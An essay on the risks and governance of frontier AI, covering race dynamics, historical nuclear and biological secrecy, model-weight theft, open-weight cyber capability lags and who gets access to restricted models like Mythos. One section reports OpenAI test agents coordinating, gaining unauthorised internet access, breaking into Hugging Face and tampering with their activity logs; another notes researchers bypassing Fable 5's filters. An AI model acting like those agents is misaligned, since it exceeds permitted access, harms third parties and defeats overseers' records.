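Some critics object to the gamble even if the odds are good. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Other critics have asked Amodei whether any public would vote to build a machine designed to replace its own labour. They argue that a democratic process would have to start by asking people whether to build such AI at all, and that asking how they would like it to behave is closer to market research.

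Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. When CBS asked him in September 2026 whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. His worry about concentrated power is fair, but he has also said that powerful AI could arrive within a year or so. If it does, its makers will have taken the gamble before that oversight exists.

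The consent argument can rule out too much. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and eight billion people will never all agree to a new technology. Their answers would also depend on the wording of the question, since people might reject a machine described as taking their jobs but accept the same machine described as curing cancer. The demand for consent is more convincing when it means that a body answerable to the public can review a project beforehand and stop it. That body might allow many risks that individuals would refuse, but the people who gain most from the project wouldn't make the decision.

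### Less careful rivals

The usual reply is that someone else will build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Yet he and Oppenheimer went ahead, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* connects their decision to the fear that German scientists were working on their own bomb.

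A race to build a weapon can continue after the rival that justified it has dropped out. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942, but Germany never came close to building one, and it surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. By then the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union had given the American project other reasons to continue. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, and hardly any of his colleagues followed.

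The reply is still sound in some cases. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 20% chance. If the careful company drops out and the careless one takes its place, the risk doubles. But the careful company's presence may also make both of them hurry. Suppose this raises their chances of causing a disaster to 15% and 25%, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is then 20%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. Whether it should take part depends on how likely it is to win and how much it speeds up the others. Both are hard to know, and each company tends to think it is the careful one.

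Sharma and Monalisa observe that every company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. The argument about rivals explains why one company might not stop alone, but not why all of them should continue if they could stop together. It is an argument for an agreement to stop, and a company that relies on it ought to be trying hard to get one.

### The cost of delay

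Supporters of faster development also argue that waiting kills people too. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, about 30 million more people would die for each year of delay, and they wouldn't have been asked for their consent either. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would not.

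This loss is serious, but it can be compared with the risk. Thirty million is a little under 0.4% of the world's eight billion or so people. If a year's delay reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations. For someone who puts the chance at 20%, reducing it to 19% would save an expected 80 million lives. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand should not wait, since even removing the risk completely would save only an expected eight million. If nobody made AI any safer during the year, the delay would lose the 30 million lives without reducing the risk.

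## Whether a dangerous capability can be kept private

A year's delay makes AI safer only if nobody else builds or steals the same AI in the meantime. The holders of a capability can lose exclusive possession of it when other people make the same discovery, spies or thieves copy it, somebody publishes it, or staff leave and take their knowledge with them. In the 1780s Britain tried to keep its cotton-spinning machines to itself by forbidding skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater sailed for America in 1789 with the designs in his memory, and by the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Sometimes a rival needs only to learn that something is possible, because they can then spend heavily on it without fearing that it will never work.

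How long a monopoly lasts also depends on how much work a rival still has to do after learning the secret. Building an atomic bomb still took a great deal of work after that point.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard tried to keep work on nuclear chain reactions secret years before anyone knew how to start one. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his chain reaction patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable.

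News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, doubted that this would happen, and when Leo Szilard asked him to keep the work secret, he answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, warning that a bomb might be possible and that a cable about stopping publication might follow. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing that month.

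Nobody had yet published the more important number, how many neutrons each fission released. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority of his colleagues, and the group asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends won over Niels Bohr, several British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington. On 31 March they cabled Paris. Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. When Szilard pressed him, he answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

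Joliot-Curie had several reasons for publishing. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and he thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. A mistaken news report had also led him to think the Americans were already publishing. These reasons were sensible for a single laboratory, but almost any laboratory could have given them. As with the unilateralist's curse, one group's decision settled the matter for all the others.

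In April his team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed. Weart thinks it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. But withholding the article might not have delayed these programmes for long. By February 1940 physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out, without publishing it, that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

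Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors, and Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could work in a reactor. German scientists did their own experiments later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many. They turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, with no government involvement.

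The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable secret that Szilard's campaign protected, but its value depended on a German mistake that a better experiment could have corrected.

### Klaus Fuchs and the American monopoly

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. From this he concluded that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so.

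Stalin also had spies inside the bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled from Germany to Britain, joined the British project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team and the following year handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British security officers had known about his politics and cleared him anyway. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, was independently passing information to the Soviet Union, so arresting Fuchs early would not have stopped the leak.

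After Hiroshima, everybody knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government itself released an official history, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. It left out the bomb's design but described several ways of producing the fissile material that had worked, so Soviet scientists could worry less about dead ends.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. General Groves had thought the American monopoly might last as long as 20 years, and many scientists had expected about five. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of people. If so, perfect security at Los Alamos would have extended the four-year monopoly to five or six years.

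The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but this gave it less power than one might expect. The bomb was as little use for ruling other countries as for ruling at home. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and they did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that year or from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe.

Staff have continued to spread nuclear technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had its own reasons for wanting a bomb, but what this one employee took made it much easier for all four countries to try to build one.

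### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced Szilard's problem in 2011, after the work was finished. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals, and had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and had no power to enforce it.

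In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but the pause lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reconsidered in March, when it had revised manuscripts and more information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad.

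The compromise failed partly because nobody found a practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous strains in Asia. The attempt at secrecy also came late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. The American government sensibly concluded that it should look for such dangers earlier. In March 2012 it told its agencies to review the risky research they were funding, so that they could ask for changes before there was anything to publish.

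### Stealing a model

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the atomic bomb, but the Soviets still had to build one. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have a copy with the same abilities as the original. With suitable software and enough chips, the thief could run it without repeating the training or understanding why it worked. He would also escape the developer's monitoring and could retrain the copy to stop refusing requests.

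The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes if each parameter uses two bytes, and a drive of that size fits in a pocket. A company can slow theft over the internet by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to send, which gives the company a chance to notice. Such a limit doesn't stop an engineer who has permission to copy the weights onto a drive.

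In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of protection based on the attackers each should withstand. The first should stop amateurs, the second professionals who pick easy targets, and the third criminal gangs and many disloyal insiders. The fourth is meant to stop ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth is meant to stop operations that those states make a top priority. RAND thought the fifth level would take years to reach and would probably require help from governments.

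Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025 and said it should stop most attackers, including organised criminals. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company with sophisticated methods. That is closer to RAND's third level than to its fourth. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND levels for more dangerous models but didn't claim to have met them. No leading company claimed at the time that it could stop a determined attack by a major power. Outsiders can't easily check even the more modest claims, because a company that published every detail of its defences would help attackers.

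Insiders are a real threat to secrecy. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Staff can also legally move between rival developers, as Jacob Coxon did before he resigned from Anthropic, and take their knowledge of which ideas worked with them.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

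A rival may not need to steal a frontier model if they can soon download one that is nearly as good. The AI research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was about equal to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company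 Zhipu AI, matched a model released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Zhipu released a better model, GLM-5.3, in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. But Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned flaws in Google's Chrome browser into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier, did so in 56. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

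Tests can also mislead in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag would become nearly eight months. Some successes may also reflect memory more than skill. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training.

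All these lags start from the day a company releases its model. If the company has already used the model internally for two months, a four-month lag means it had a six-month head start.

### The 32-step network

One of AISI's tests illustrates the lag. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers, and a model has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack.

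An open-weight model did the same that summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it did. In April only one model, a closed one, had completed the attack, and about four months later a downloadable model could do it too.

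| Model | Weights | Runs finished, out of 10 | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 1 | 17 |
| Best American models by July | Closed | 6 or 7 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 came four months after Mythos Preview, but its average was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February. The number of finished runs is weaker evidence of a difference, since a model with a 30% chance of finishing each run would still have about a 15% chance of finishing at most one in ten. Kimi K3 was further behind at turning software flaws into attacks, where it scored 32% against 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers,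 may explain the gap. That would make sense if the American models refused to demonstrate such attacks, because a developer can copy only the answers it gets.

The simulated network was also deliberately easy to attack. Its designers included no defenders, planted a route through it, and gave the models access at the start. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in.

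By December, closed models had solved a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network with no planted route. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and models solved it the first time it was used. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. It also reports that this network had no human defenders either, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI has published results on this test only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet say how far behind open-weight models are.

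A particular ability, then, seems to stay exclusive for only a few months, while the leading developers stay ahead by continuing to build something better. Someone who wants to kill needs only a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist. Dominating everyone else requires staying ahead of the people who would resist, so the lead matters more for that purpose than the absolute level of capability.

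### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can do harm even while its developer keeps it private. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and each was supposed to work in isolation. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

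METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Its investigators judged that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring system worked, and less at stealing the answers. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had exclusive control of these agents, yet for a week it did not know what they had done. The damage was nowhere near a catastrophe, and agents in a hacking test are not typical of a company's internal AI. But restricting access protects people only from the users it excludes, so it did not prevent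 this attack by OpenAI's own agents.

### Who gains from the delay

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Those with early access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies Mythos Preview first for this reason. The lag matters because a company can ban users of a closed model or withdraw it, but it can't retrieve open weights that people have downloaded.

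When programmers publish a correction to open software, attackers can read it to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned corrections in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore face a separate deadline for each flaw they announce, and those who are slow to repair it may be worse off for having announced it.

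Large technology companies can probably use four months well, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may not be able to do much even in four years. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October and expects the rise in discoveries to take a long time to level off. He takes the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, which is fair as long as those teams can keep up.

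The defenders' advantage over people with open models may also be small. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its goals in simulated networks and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. On the harder network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek achieved 21. An attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's model, so an attacker could fail several times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with the better model.

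A delay of months helps much less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch. If an open-weight model appeared that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, four months' warning would hardly be enough to start work on a vaccine.

A lead most reliably benefits the developer, which can use the model from the first day without waiting for anyone to repair anything. A few months is too short to build an army of robots but long enough to break into many computers. The lead would be worth more if AI sped up its own development. Defenders can start preparing only when they learn that a capability exists, so if the developer says nothing for the first three months of a four-month lead, defenders have one month left.

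## Who decides who may use the most dangerous AI models

Early access to a dangerous model helps only the defenders whom the developer includes. In 2026 no US law specified who should get such a model first, so Anthropic and OpenAI made their own lists. The US government intervened in June.

### How Anthropic chose the first partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their own code first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain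 important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

Most of these choices are easy to defend. Billions of people rely on software from Apple, Google and Microsoft, and attackers would probably look there first. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, which means some of Anthropic's investors were among the first to benefit from its choice. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because any sensible list would have included them.

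The partners' agreements limited what they could tell anyone else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Dario Amodei (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE*, 2026). He wanted a large hospital that used Mythos to find a flaw to be free to warn smaller hospitals that relied on similar software. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and their contracts provided it. By 18 May it had changed the terms so that partners could share their findings with one another, other companies, the authorities and the public.

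Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a company with a serious unrepaired flaw doesn't want anyone else to announce it. But the smaller hospitals had no part in negotiating the terms. They needed a congressman to notice the problem, and he could only ask Anthropic to fix it.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, sectors mostly missing from the first group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then, the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic thought that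 hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced tools, so the enlarged programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that releasing abilities like these to everyone would require very robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of Glasswing partners received, but with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it seems to have settled for strong ones, since Fable 5's filters deliberately blocked many harmless requests as well. Outsiders had little means of judging whether the safeguards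 were strong enough.

Amazon researchers soon got around the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

The government learned of the Amazon report and took it much more seriously. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, wherever they were. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend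 access to Fable 5*, the company complained that the letter did not explain the security concern, and called the affair a misunderstanding.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that more than 100 American institutions could have the model back. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

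Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the order. S&P Global quotes him as saying the government had made its own evaluation and hadn't acted on a phone call. He said CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, did the evaluation. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the evidence for such a drastic order was probably weak, although officials may have known things they couldn't publish.

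### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department based the order on its power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes several problems with this legal basis. In advice published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas the order applied to every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians.

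*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the rules for foreigners inside the United States concern the release of technology, and that someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The government could answer that foreign companies might train their own models on a model's replies. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules don't cover giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled programmer can use the program to reconstruct something like its source code.

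The critics seem to have the better argument. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on the question.

The order also needed very few people's agreement. Kessler said this kind of letter doesn't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. So one department took a product away from customers around the world by sending a private letter on a Friday evening.

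### Where this left Europe

European officials had been trying to get access to Mythos for months. In the spring, according to IAPP, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In late May it offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides were negotiating partly over how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. They had not reached an agreement when the American order stopped the talks.

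The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists ENISA among the organisations the order cut off. But the European Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA therefore seems to have lost only an offer of access.

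ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. It also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The European Commission has begun work on a secure platform for testing such models and hopes to finish it by the end of 2026.

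The European Union has about 450 million people and its own AI law. The Commission had hinted that it would use its new powers under that law, which took effect in August, to get access if necessary. ENISA still waited more than three months for access, first because it had no agreement with the company and then because of the American government.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI and Anthropic both disliked the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default, and Anthropic's call for a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an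 unsafe release under such a process.

By August OpenAI was expanding its own programme, Daybreak, for organisations that defend computer systems. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) announced two levels of access and argued that trusted defenders should have the best AI before attackers could use similar tools on a large scale. OpenAI decides who qualifies by considering the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. These criteria are reasonable but so general that a rejected applicant would struggle to show that OpenAI had misapplied them.

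On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Roughly, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but restrict its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Members of the Daybreak Blue programme would get access later (OpenAI).

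OpenAI also had a commercial interest in these customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new head of sales. That gives OpenAI a reason to admit more defenders, which is probably good for security, but also a reason to prefer those who can pay.

### What the developer keeps for itself

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who set the limits | Who had full access outside the company |
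|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 |
| 12 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Nobody |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Approved American organisations |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | A small group of testers |
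| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Organisations that pass its vetting |

Restricting who else may use a model doesn't restrict the developer. Even the order of 12 June, by far the harshest of these measures, never applied to Anthropic's American employees. In a company with a few thousand employees, most may not have full access, so very few people could be able to use the model for whatever they like.

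The developer usually also judges how dangerous a model is, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic does with its thresholds for biological weapons. A developer can sell to more people by playing down a danger, or get a lot of free publicity by exaggerating it. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, since they aren't allowed to test the abilities in question.

The restrictions have loosened somewhat. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens, the fragments of text a model reads. Mythos Preview cost $25. At the lower price, vetting is a bigger obstacle than cost for most organisations.

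### Schneier's criticism and the need for a head start

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, published a careful early criticism of Glasswing in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They accept that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, but object that a private company was deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, patients and households would suffer from a decision they had no say in.

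Schneier and Lie also thought Anthropic had published too little for anyone to assess its decision. Anthropic reported that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the company's previous best model. The company said security contractors had agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 cases they reviewed. But it didn't disclose how often Mythos raised false alarms. If a model found every real flaw but reported thousands of imaginary ones, many skilled people would still have to check its work.

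They also worried about unusual software. AI models tend to do best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and Linux. An attacker who understood medical devices or factory controls could supply the knowledge a model lacked, and would be attacking systems that none of Anthropic's partners had examined. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted independent audits and access for academics and specialists in such fields. The June expansion partly addressed this by adding health care, power and water. But giving a dangerous model to more specialists also gives more people a chance to leak or misuse it.

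They also pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. This supports their complaint that outsiders couldn't judge how special Mythos was. But it weakens their complaint about Anthropic's power, because a company can't decide who gets defended first if others can use nearly the same tool.

The argument for Glasswing is that somebody had to get access to Mythos before everyone else. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Rep. Latta. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day, attackers could have found many of the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who has long worked on cybersecurity, praised the companies for sharing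 information and computing capacity (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Statement on Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026).

This is a good argument for restricting the model, and Schneier and Lie mostly accept it, but it is weaker as a case for letting the developer choose the recipients. A public body could have given Apple and Microsoft the same head start and published its reasons for leaving others out, though none was ready to do so in April 2026. The government's intervention two months later also switched the model off for the defenders who were using it, so official control would not necessarily have been wiser.

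Finding flaws has also become easier than fixing them. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws its models find. A head start is worth much less to an organisation that spends it finding flaws without fixing them.

### Promises that gave way

Until the law settles these questions, the public depends on the companies' good behaviour, and their past conduct is the main evidence about that.

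In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed the other two main figures, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, with concerns about both. They wrote that one aim of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but told Musk that his own proposal could give him absolute control. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

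The email shows that people who knew one another well, and were building the technology, didn't think good intentions were enough and wanted a structure that would prevent one person from taking control. It doesn't show that any of them wanted to be a dictator. OpenAI kept a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive. This structure failed its first serious test in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and employees forced his return by threatening to leave. Those employees had a strong financial interest in the outcome, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

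Anthropic's promise in its 2023 safety policy was easier to check. The company would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In early April, Gottheimer asked the company to explain recent leaks of its source code and its changes to its internal safety policies (Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026)).

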